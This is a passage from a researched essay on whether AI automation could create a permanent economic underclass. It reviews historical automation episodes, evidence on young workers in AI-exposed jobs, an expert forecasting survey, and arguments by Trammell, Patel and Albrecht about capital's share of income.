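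This is good evidence for the optimists, though not quite as strong as it sounds. The estimated change in young women's employment rate was close to zero, but the margin of error was about 0.8 percentage points either way, slightly more than the roughly 0.7 percent of the group who had worked in the lost operator jobs. The data therefore fit full replacement best, but do not firmly rule out that many of the jobs had no replacement.

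Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family-history records to trace them through marriages and name changes. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than similar operators in cities that had not switched. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, the change had pushed about one in ten into a lower-paying occupation.

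The economy also had a long time to adjust. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T took nearly a century to automate the work completely (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). Mechanical switches couldn't type letters or serve lunch, so the women could still find work in offices and restaurants, though replacement jobs were scarcer in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

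### Sixty years of slow wages in Britain

A whole economy can take longer to adjust than one occupation. *Engels’ pause* (Allen, 2009) compares growth in output per worker with growth in real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) during British industrialization.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Up 46 percent | Up 12 percent |
| 1840–1900 | Up 90 percent | Up 123 percent |

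Ricardo and Karl Marx both expected wages to stay flat permanently, and by 1900 they were clearly wrong. But wages stayed flat for 60 years, which is longer than a working life, so many people who started work in 1780 never saw the recovery.

In Allen's explanation, the new technology made capital more valuable, and the yearly return on it rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent. Owners saved and invested much of this profit. Once they had built enough mills, machines and railways to use the technology fully, wages rose along with output.

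Other historians dispute parts of this account. Crafts uses newer data in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022) and finds that labor's share of national income changed little. Wages lagged behind output when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, but roughly kept pace when adjusted for the prices of what they produced. Crafts attributes the slow wage growth to slow technological progress, and an earlier version of the paper concludes that economists seeking an example of labor-saving technology badly damaging the labor share "must look elsewhere". In both accounts, workers' living standards lagged behind economic growth for decades.

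If Allen is right about why wages recovered, the precedent is less reassuring about the effects of AI. Investment helped British workers because new mills needed people to run them. If machines can run the new machines, more investment will not raise wages in this way.

### Work that buyers want a person to do

Imas argues that relational work, in which the customer is paying partly for the person, could keep its value even if machines could do every task. A machine that performed the same task would be providing a different product, so wages would not be capped at the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker, as they are in Restrepo's model.

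Imas opens with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and then decided this was a mistake. It is now hiring more baristas per store because its managers found that hospitality and handwritten notes on cups made customers stay longer. Imas expects this kind of work to extend beyond baristas and dancers. A machine could do a doctor's paperwork and analysis while patients paid extra for a person to explain the diagnosis and comfort them. He also lists teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and guides, in sectors that he says employ nearly 50 million Americans.

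He expects demand for such work to grow because people want what others cannot have, and this desire is hard to satisfy. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not get it.

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested whether this applies to machine-made goods. They had people bid real money for an art print, which they described as made by either a person or an AI, and as either the only copy or one of many. Imas told Patel that a unique print sold for much more if a person had made it, that the price of the human-made print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, and that the number of copies made no difference to the AI-made print. His essay, however, reports that being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print and 21 percent to that of an AI-made one. The two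 accounts conflict on whether uniqueness adds value to AI art. If it does, companies could sell limited editions of machine-made goods to the same buyers.

If the fall in price at 500 copies holds more widely, it is good news for employment. An artist who cannot sell each of 500 copies for the price of a single one cannot serve the whole market alone, which leaves room for other artists.

Other research suggests that people prefer human work, but how strongly is uncertain. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people liked the same paintings less when told that an AI had made them, and similar studies of music and news headlines. Research described by Columbia Business School found that people valued art labeled as human-made more highly only when they saw it next to art labeled as AI-made. This suggests people devalue AI art more than they prize human art, and the advantage might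 fade if shoppers rarely compared the two. A researcher who studied a market for creative goods says in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article that AI-made works substitute for human-made ones.

Photography is a partial precedent. Imas points out in *Someday we will all be artists* that many portrait painters lost their livelihoods to the camera after 1839, but painting as an art flourished by turning to what cameras could not do. As with the telephone operators, later generations did better than the people whose work the machine replaced.

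Most of the evidence concerns art, where buyers probably care more about the maker than in almost any other purchase. Imas told Patel that nobody has the data needed to say which jobs are relational. Researchers would have to measure, job by job, how much more customers would pay to keep a person involved.

### New things for machines to make

The economist Philip Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, doubts that relational work can keep the labor share high. He begins Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) by showing how strong the opposite case could be. Suppose people get satisfaction *u* from an amount *K* of machine-made goods and an amount *L* of human services:

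*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

In this example, machine-made goods can provide at most 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1. Each additional unit of either adds less satisfaction than the one before, and prices depend on how much the last unit adds. If *L* stays at 1 while *K* grows, people spend 9 percent of their money on human services when *K* is 1, 52 percent when it is 5, and 99 percent when it is 10. By then, they have so many machine-made goods that more would add almost no satisfaction, while human services are as scarce as before.

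Trammell thinks this will probably not happen, because inventors will keep giving people new things to want. Suppose *K* rises from 5 to 50, but new inventions also raise the limit on satisfaction from 10 to 100 and let people enjoy ten times as much before they lose interest. The share of spending on human services then falls from 52 percent to about 10 percent.

His historical example is Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there could have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend nearly everything else on singers, because no technology could reduce the singing a song requires. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers and buy cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. In the United States, the entire arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1 percent of the economy, and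 its wages make up less than 0.6 percent.

Another obstacle is that a concert takes up an evening people could spend on something else. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might turn down a human performance even if it were free. Trammell compares this to passengers who prefer a driverless taxi and would not switch to a human driver at any price.

Imas replies that rich people already spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and personal service, so everyone might do the same once they are rich. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell answers that the rich have done this since the Dark Ages. Ordinary people have since become far richer, but the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero. A study by the economist Joachim Hubmer, which both cite, supports Trammell on this point. Richer American households spend a larger share on products that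 take a lot of labor to make, yet labor's share of income has fallen as the country has grown richer.

Trammell's argument is convincing about singers, but Imas's category also includes teachers and nurses, whom the Mongolian example leaves out. Trammell and Imas also disagree less than they seem to. Imas accepts that the labor share may fall and claims only that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy. Trammell predicts labor's share of income but takes no position on whether wages will rise. Total pay can rise while the labor share falls, but that would not help most people if the money went mainly to a few stars, which Trammell also raises as a possibility.

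The Mongolian example also leaves out the workers who made the cars and smartphones. These new goods drew spending away from singers, but making and selling them employed millions of people in mines, factories and shops. Workers did well because their labor was needed, whether or not buyers cared that a person was involved.

### Lending expertise to less trained workers

AI could also help people do work they now lack the training for. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Beginners and weaker agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their work got slightly worse. The assistant's suggestions drew on what the best agents did.

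*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment in which 776 Procter & Gamble employees worked on ideas for new products. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also helped employees with little experience in product development perform more like those who did it regularly.

Better performance does not guarantee better pay. Imas summarizes a paper in which David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that a technology's effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks it removes. Accounting software took over the simple parts of bookkeeping. The remaining work was more specialized, so pay rose but fewer people qualified for it. In warehouses, inventory systems took over the harder parts, so more people could do the job and employment grew, but pay fell. An AI that supplies expertise would often have an effect like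 that of the inventory systems, opening skilled occupations to newcomers and reducing what existing workers earn for their training. This would narrow the gaps between workers without making most of them unemployable.

The benefit lasts only as long as the work still requires a person. Both experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026. An assistant that can tell a beginner what to write to a customer is close to being able to write to the customer itself, and if one person can do the work of two, a company may employ only one. Autor and Thompson also consider a future in which AI makes expertise so plentiful that it loses all market value.

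### Whether machines can do the new work

In each of the historical cases, machines took over particular tasks, and only people could learn whatever work came next. A tractor could not do factory work, for example, and a telephone switch could not type. Trammell told Patel that in one sense nobody has ever completely automated anything. He said that even for American computers and electronics, only about half the value goes to capital and the rest goes to people, counting the whole supply chain, including the production of the machines that make them.

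If AI and robots could design a new product and run its whole supply chain, buying it would not employ anyone. The household that saves $30 on food could spend the money on such a product, but none of it would become wages. People would still have relational work, and could still compete with machines for other work at the low wages described earlier.

The historical record therefore supports the optimists' expectation of new jobs as long as AI leaves a good deal of ordinary work that only people can do. Even then, many of the people who lose their old jobs may not benefit. The record is a much weaker guide if AI can learn both new occupations and old ones, as Amodei expects.

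## What employment data and expert forecasts show so far

Overall employment is a poor test of the permanent-underclass claim. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise as machines take over the first tasks and collapse only when automation is nearly complete. High employment and rising pay today would therefore be consistent with either an economy that is adjusting well or one in which wages will later collapse.

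If the claim is right, employers should want fewer people whose work AI can already partly do. As AI improves, job losses should spread from beginners to experienced workers and from a few occupations to many, and displaced workers should struggle to find comparable work. It would count against the claim if these workers moved into other jobs, as young women did after AT&T automated its switchboards, or if demand for them recovered while AI kept improving.

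### How researchers measure exposure

Few datasets record which workers use AI, so most researchers compare occupations by their "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work AI could speed up or do. The best-known ratings, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, start from a list of the tasks in each occupation. People and the AI model GPT-4 rated each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes. A task counts fully if a language model alone could do this, and half if the model would need extra software. Suppose a paralegal's job has 20 tasks. If a language model alone could halve the time for eight of them, and could do so for another six only with extra software, the job's exposure is (8 + 0.5 × 6)/20 = 0.55.

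A high score does not mean that AI will replace the worker. If paralegals can work twice as fast, a law firm might employ half as many, or it might cut its prices and win so much business that it needs more of them. Anthropic publishes data that help separate these cases. It sorts conversations with Claude by task, and by whether people have the AI do the task or help them do it. The data cover only one company's users, and Claude does the sorting.

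### Fewer beginners in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August update of a study first released a year earlier. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The study ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into fifths.

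The data show no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

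Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. The two most exposed fifths of jobs employed about 57 percent of the age group's workers in 2022, so an 11 percent fall there reduced the group's total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in the other jobs added back about 4 percent, so the total fell by about 2 percent. Employment grew in every older age group.

Employers mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing the ones they had. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure. Reduced hiring is less painful than mass layoffs, but it can do lasting harm if people never get the first job where they would have learned the work.

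Pay has hardly changed. Among people in every age group who stayed with the same employer, base pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly in jobs exposed to AI. Starting pay for young people showed no clear link to exposure. These figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Employers also tend to avoid cutting pay, so weaker demand for workers may reduce hiring well before it reduces wages.

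The decline in employment among young workers was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude. In occupations where they mostly use it as a helper, employment was flat or rising, especially among workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence that AI is involved in the decline.

They suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has, and complements knowledge that comes from experience. This could be consistent with the earlier customer-support experiment, in which AI helped beginners most, because a company may need fewer beginners if each one gets more done.

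In occupations that employ few college graduates, the gap extended to workers up to age 30, so experience seems to give less protection to people without degrees. This is slightly closer to Amodei's fear that AI will overtake less able people first, though education and experience are rough measures of ability.

### Interest rates and pandemic hiring

The timing also fits other explanations. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make firms cautious, and the easiest way to cut staff costs is to stop hiring. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and would have cut back anyway. Fortune reported in June 2026 that critics, including economists at Google, had immediately disputed the Stanford team's findings.

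Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used firms with records going back to 2018 to check whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

| What the estimate allows for | Gap in percentage points | Approximate margin of error |
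|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | ±8 |
| How often the job allows remote work | 15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 | ±10 |
| All three | 8 | ±11 |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it could miss effects on office work. The gap also kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall, which is more convincing evidence.

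Over-hiring by technology companies cannot account for much of the gap either, because the results barely change when computer occupations are excluded and are only slightly weaker when technology firms are. It is harder to rule out that exposed occupations in general were losing the gains of an early-pandemic boom. They had gained about 13 points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline may only have undone the boom, but the other 17 put exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position relative to the least exposed.

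Education is the most serious difficulty with the comparison. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap, and the margin of error then includes zero. If graduates are struggling for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may affect graduates most because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. The available data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

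The 19 percent figure probably also overstates what happened nationally, because ADP's clients are larger than typical firms and its sample contains more people in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell 13 points behind in the ADP data but only about 2 points behind in a large national survey, where the margin of error included zero. Both sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. The difference comes from education, health care and public administration, where the national survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Some young people may therefore have found exposed jobs with employers outside the ADP sample, though changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference.

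Other researchers have found similar declines but have not always attributed them to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites studies that found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes Danish research that also found fewer young people in exposed jobs. However, the decline was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI, as it should have been if AI was the direct cause. The paper also cites an American study showing that wages in highly exposed industries have not fallen.

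Together, these studies make it likely that job prospects have worsened for beginners in office jobs exposed to AI, and fairly likely that AI is one reason. The size of AI's effect is still uncertain.

### What European firms report and expect

Many firms have started using AI but have not yet gained much from it. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms between February and April. About two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and 31 percent of those using it said it had already made them more productive. Firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

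Using a survey of firms across the euro area, the French central bank, Banque de France (2026), found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This does not show that AI creates jobs overall, because growing firms may be more willing to buy new technology, and a firm that expands may take business and workers from its rivals. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because the technology is too new and firms still make only modest use of it. It also reports an apparent slowdown in young workers' employment, which it says could be linked to AI.

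### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Some companies, including the payments firm Block, have attributed layoffs to AI. These announcements attract more attention than payroll statistics but are much weaker evidence. A company that hired too many people or lost customers has a reason to blame AI, since investors would rather hear about efficiency than about mistakes. DG Trésor notes that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for layoffs made for other reasons.

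Even an honest announcement of job cuts would reveal little about the whole economy. It covers the people who leave one company but not the people other companies hire, and it cannot show whether the company will later need to replace the workers it cut. Some companies may also be cutting jobs because they expect AI to do the work, before they know whether it can.

In the ADP data, fewer people are leaving exposed jobs than before, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were causing large numbers of layoffs. However, one Californian study that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite found signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, so AI may be causing layoffs in some places, but too few to appear in the national pattern.

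### The forecasting survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and his co-authors asked people to predict what AI will do to the American economy by 2030 and 2050. The final sample contained 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only a small fraction of the nearly 4,900 experts invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups.

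Participants gave one set of forecasts based on everything they believed, and others that assumed a particular pace of AI progress up to the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can, and robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in any American home.
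- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It completes years of research in days, weeks or months, manages companies as well as highly competent chief executives, and controls robots that can do the most demanding factory work.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how widely firms use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

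The next table shows each group's median forecast for 2050. The growth figures are yearly averages for the five years before that. "AI experts" combines company staff with policy researchers because the published results don't separate them. The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Recent level | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid progress | AI experts, overall | AI experts, rapid progress |
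|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

Economists expected smaller changes by 2030. They forecast that rapid AI progress would raise economic growth to 3.3 percent and the richest tenth's share of wealth to 75 percent, and would lower labor force participation to about 59 percent.

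Much of the expected fall in labor force participation comes from an aging population rather than AI. Even with slow AI progress, economists expected a rate of 59.2 percent in 2050. Rapid progress lowers it by a further 4.2 points, which Karger and colleagues translate into roughly 10 million lost jobs. That would be a severe loss, but most people who would otherwise be in the labor force would still be in it. Economists also expected the median household's yearly income, after inflation, to rise from about $80,600 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050 under rapid progress. The wealth forecast has a precedent, since the richest tenth last held 80 percent of American wealth in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute.

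Economists and AI experts disagreed less than they appear to in public debate. AI experts gave rapid progress only a slightly higher chance (16 percent) and made almost the same forecast for labor force participation. They differed more on who would gain. Under rapid progress, AI experts expected much faster growth than economists did, but a lower median household income ($95,000). They expected labor's share of business output to fall from about 55 percent to 40 percent, while economists expected it to fall to 45 percent. The AI experts' forecast is somewhat closer to the underclass claim, but still far from it.

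Economists mostly cited slow adoption to explain why they expected so little to change even if AI could outdo people at most tasks. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, and it takes years to build power plants, data centers and robot factories. This argument is strong for 2030 but weaker for 2050, because firms would then have had 20 years to adopt AI that was already as cheap and reliable as a person. Karger and his co-authors acknowledge that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts toward past trends.

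### How far economists disagree

The median forecasts leave out a lot of uncertainty. Assuming rapid AI progress, the middle half of economists predicted labor force participation rates between 50 and 60 percent in 2050. When each economist's own uncertainty is included, the group's combined forecast gave about a one-in-seven chance of a rate below 45 percent. A fall that large would mean tens of millions of people leaving the labor force.

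The disagreement is mainly about economics. Karger and his co-authors attributed about 40 percent of the spread in the 2050 participation forecasts to differences between economists over what a given level of AI would do, and less than 1 percent to differences over how fast AI would advance. Most of the rest came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics could still be about AI, because economists may have imagined different AI systems when they read the same scenario.

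A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey, but predicted the same participation rate of 55 percent if it happened. The panel's 51 computer scientists were more pessimistic. Assuming rapid progress, their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 50 percent, and a quarter of them predicted 30 percent or less. A rate of 30 percent would be much closer to what the underclass claim describes. Computer scientists may understand better than economists what AI could do, but they have less expertise in how economies respond.

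AI progress since the survey closed has been uneven, but in intellectual work it most resembles the path to the rapid scenario. In programming, AI often completes tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The slow scenario describes roughly that level for the end of 2030, so AI has reached it about four years early. The moderate and rapid scenarios also depend on robots, which do not seem to have advanced nearly as fast. Still, the 14 percent chance that economists gave to rapid progress now looks too low, so their forecasts for that scenario deserve more attention than their overall forecasts.

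### What partial automation can reveal

All the employment data come from an economy in which people still do most of the work. They can show whether AI is reducing demand for particular workers and whether those workers find other jobs, but not what happens when no jobs are left that people do better or more cheaply than machines. If Korinek and Suh's model is right, wage data could look good until shortly before wages collapse.

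The shortfall in employment among young workers is equally weak evidence that an underclass is forming. Earlier technologies also closed off occupations to beginners, and the next generation usually found other work. The evidence would be stronger if experienced workers' employment fell in jobs exposed to AI without rising elsewhere, especially if their pay fell too. The American payroll data showed no such pattern through June 2026.

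## Who would receive the income that workers lose

Suppose a company replaces a clerk who earned $60,000 a year with $5,000 worth of computing. The company's owners may keep the other $55,000 as profit, the AI supplier may take some of it by charging more than $5,000, or competitors may force the company to pass it on to customers through lower prices. People who predict a permanent underclass assume that owners will get nearly all of it, and that few people will be owners.

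Trammell and Patel make the most detailed argument for this in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

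### Why more capital used to help workers

In Piketty's account, the rich save more of their income than other people and earn higher returns, so they own a growing share of all capital. Trammell and Patel accept this, but point out that concentrated ownership makes incomes very unequal only if the assets bring in a lot of income. Two companies grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which hardly affects inequality because carrots are a tiny part of the economy. For inequality to keep growing, capital's share of national income also has to rise as owners accumulate more capital.

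In the past, however, as owners accumulated machines, there were too few workers to use them all, so each additional machine was worth less and workers became more valuable. A carpenter with two hands, for example, has little use for a third hammer. Trammell and Patel compare capital to water in a desert where a few people own all the oases and can charge a great deal. If every owner digs new oases until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity grows. The owners then earn less in total than before, and everyone who buys water is better off.

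Whether capital behaves like this depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labor. If wages rise by 10 percent compared with the cost of machinery, and firms respond by using 5 percent more machinery per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. If they use 20 percent more, it is about 2. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers that share if the elasticity is below 1.

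Most of the evidence suggests that the elasticity has been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. Among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labor, which suggests that labor is the scarce input. Piketty's main evidence for an elasticity above 1 is that the capital share dipped in Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century, when they had relatively little capital. With an elasticity below 1, the share should have risen. But both countries regulated capital unusually tightly then, and the economist Matthew Rognlie found that the pattern reverses after excluding housing and adjusting for depreciation and prices.

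Trammell and Patel expect AI and robotics to push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1. Robots that can build, operate and repair other robots stay useful as they multiply, because they don't need human workers to run them. The correction that used to limit inequality would then stop working, and Piketty's spiral would begin.

### Labor's share and workers' pay

Trammell and Patel argue in words, but economists usually write the relationship as a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

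*Y* = [*a* × *K*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *a*) × *L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labor and *σ* is the elasticity. With one unit each of capital and labor, output is 1 and *a* is the capital share. If *a* is 0.4, owners start with 0.4 and workers with 0.6.

Now multiply capital by 100 and keep the number of workers the same. If the elasticity is 2, the powers inside the brackets are ½ and the power outside is 2, so

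*Y* = (0.4 × 10 + 0.6)² = 4.6² ≈ 21.2.

Capital contributes 4 of the 4.6 inside the brackets, so its share is about 87 percent. Workers get the remaining 13 percent of 21.2, or about 2.76. This is 4.6 times what they had before, even though their share has fallen from 60 percent to 13 percent.

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, all the exponents are −1, and having 100 times as many machines raises output to 1/(0.4/100 + 0.6), or about 1.66. The capital share falls below 1 percent, and owners earn 97 percent less in total from their machines.

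| Elasticity | Output | Capital share | Owners' total income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as high | 0.7% | Down 97% | 2.7 times as high |
| 1 | 6.3 times as high | 40% | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high |
| 2 | 21 times as high | 87% | 46 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 41 times as high | 98.5% | 100 times as high | Unchanged |

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove more generally that wages can rise while labor's share falls, provided the economy is competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output. For any amount of capital per worker, there is a labor share at which wages are highest. If labor's share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises wages. They support this with data from the United States and 11 other industrialized countries. But below that level, a further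 fall in labor's share comes with lower wages.

The worked example may also be more favorable to workers than full automation would be, because it adds machines without changing what they can do. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse when machines become able to do the tasks that had kept labor scarce, and in Barnett's, a fixed supply of land lowers wages. The formula includes neither effect. Trammell and Patel do not claim that wages will fall, and they say in a later note that wages under full automation "may even be very high".

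### Who owns the capital

If income shifts from work to ownership, its distribution will come to resemble that of wealth, which is much more unequal. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for American incomes at 0.42 before redistribution, and for wealth at 0.75. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, but revised it after their source disappeared from the web.) About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

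If everyone's wealth consisted of shares in one fund that held all the country's capital, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100 percent. The highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63.

Trammell and Patel expect the real figure to be higher, because people own different kinds of capital. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a modest house in Kansas City does not become more productive when robots arrive. Company shares probably would pay more, but few people own many of them. In 2023, American households' holdings of publicly traded stock broke down like this:

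| Group, by wealth | Share of stock owned |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorer half | 1% |

If holdings were equal within each group, the Gini coefficient would be 0.9. Trammell and Patel think the true figure is well above that, since the richest 1 percent are very unequal among themselves. Total wealth is a little more evenly spread. The richest tenth hold about 71 percent of it, according to figures Karger and colleagues gave their forecasters.

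In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, if people owned all capital in the same proportions as they own stock and wages were divided equally, the poorer half's share of national income would fall from about 30 percent to 7 percent, while the share of the richest 1 percent would rise from 22 percent to 47 percent. The poorer half's income would still grow fivefold, while the income of the richest 1 percent would grow 45-fold.

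Nearly 90 percent of the poorer half's income would still be wages. If those wages disappeared and nothing else changed, dividends from 1 percent of the capital would leave the poorer half with about 60 percent of its original income, because capital would be earning much more. But that is an average across the group, and 42 percent of Americans owned no stock in 2022.

Small investors may also struggle to invest in the fastest-growing companies. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by the time Trammell and Patel wrote. Young AI companies often stay private for years, and only their founders, employees and large investors can own them directly. Trammell and Patel accept that AI might reverse this trend, for instance by making it cheaper to pool small savings or to judge what a private company is worth.

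The same reasoning applies to countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because modern equipment made their many workers far more productive. If machines no longer need workers, poor countries lose that advantage, and a country's income per person depends mainly on how much capital its people own. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries. Trammell and Patel add that differences in saving and inheritance would then keep widening the gaps, so they call for a global tax on capital.

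### Whether labor's share could fall to zero

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but objects that a rise to 70 percent is very different from a rise to 100. He thinks labor's share can reach zero only under one of two extreme conditions.

One condition is that machines are perfect substitutes for people everywhere in the economy. The wage would then stay at whatever a machine would cost for the same work, as the last row of the earlier table shows, so Albrecht goes too far in saying that labor would be worthless. Labor's share of income would shrink because the number of machines would grow. Perfect substitution is also close to what full automation means, so anyone who calls it extreme is doubting that full automation will happen, perhaps because buyers will still want some things from people.

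The other condition is that owners never stop adding capital. An investor will buy another machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and compensate for the wait to get the money back. Albrecht suggests about 3 percent a year as compensation for waiting. He thinks advanced AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because next year's equipment makes this year's obsolete. A new machine would therefore have to earn about 33 percent of its cost every year, however many machines already existed.

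How much this matters is easiest to see with numbers. Keep the elasticity at 2, and suppose a dollar of machinery starts out earning 40 cents a year before any loss of value. As capital grows to *K* times its original amount, the formula gives earnings per dollar of

16 + 24/√*K* cents.

Investors stop adding machines when capital has roughly doubled and yearly earnings per dollar of machines have dropped to 33 cents. The capital share is then only 48 percent. But if equipment lost 10 percent of its value a year, investors would need only 13 cents. Earnings never fall below 16 cents, so investors would keep building forever and the capital share would approach 100 percent.

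Albrecht's argument therefore works only while equipment goes out of date quickly, which happens because new equipment keeps getting better. Albrecht acknowledges that those improvements also raise what investors can earn. If progress eventually slowed, machines would lose value mainly through wear, which Albrecht puts at 5 percent a year for illustration. Investors would then need to earn about 8 percent. Obsolescence seems more likely to slow the fall in labor's share than to stop it.

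A shortage of land or energy, which Albrecht also mentions, would limit the growth of capital for longer, but it would not help workers much. If every new robot needs land and there is no more land, the extra income goes to landowners.

An underclass could form even if labor's share of income never reaches zero. In a later essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell notes that the share might settle below 5 percent, which would concentrate wealth almost as much as a share of zero. Still, Albrecht is right that the period between today's economy and one where labor earns nothing could last for decades, and that pay during that period depends on much more than capital's share.

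### Which companies would profit

"Capital" covers a restaurant's oven, a power station and a stake in OpenAI, and their owners will not gain equally. For this reason, Krugman (2026) warns in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* against treating the owners of capital as a single class.

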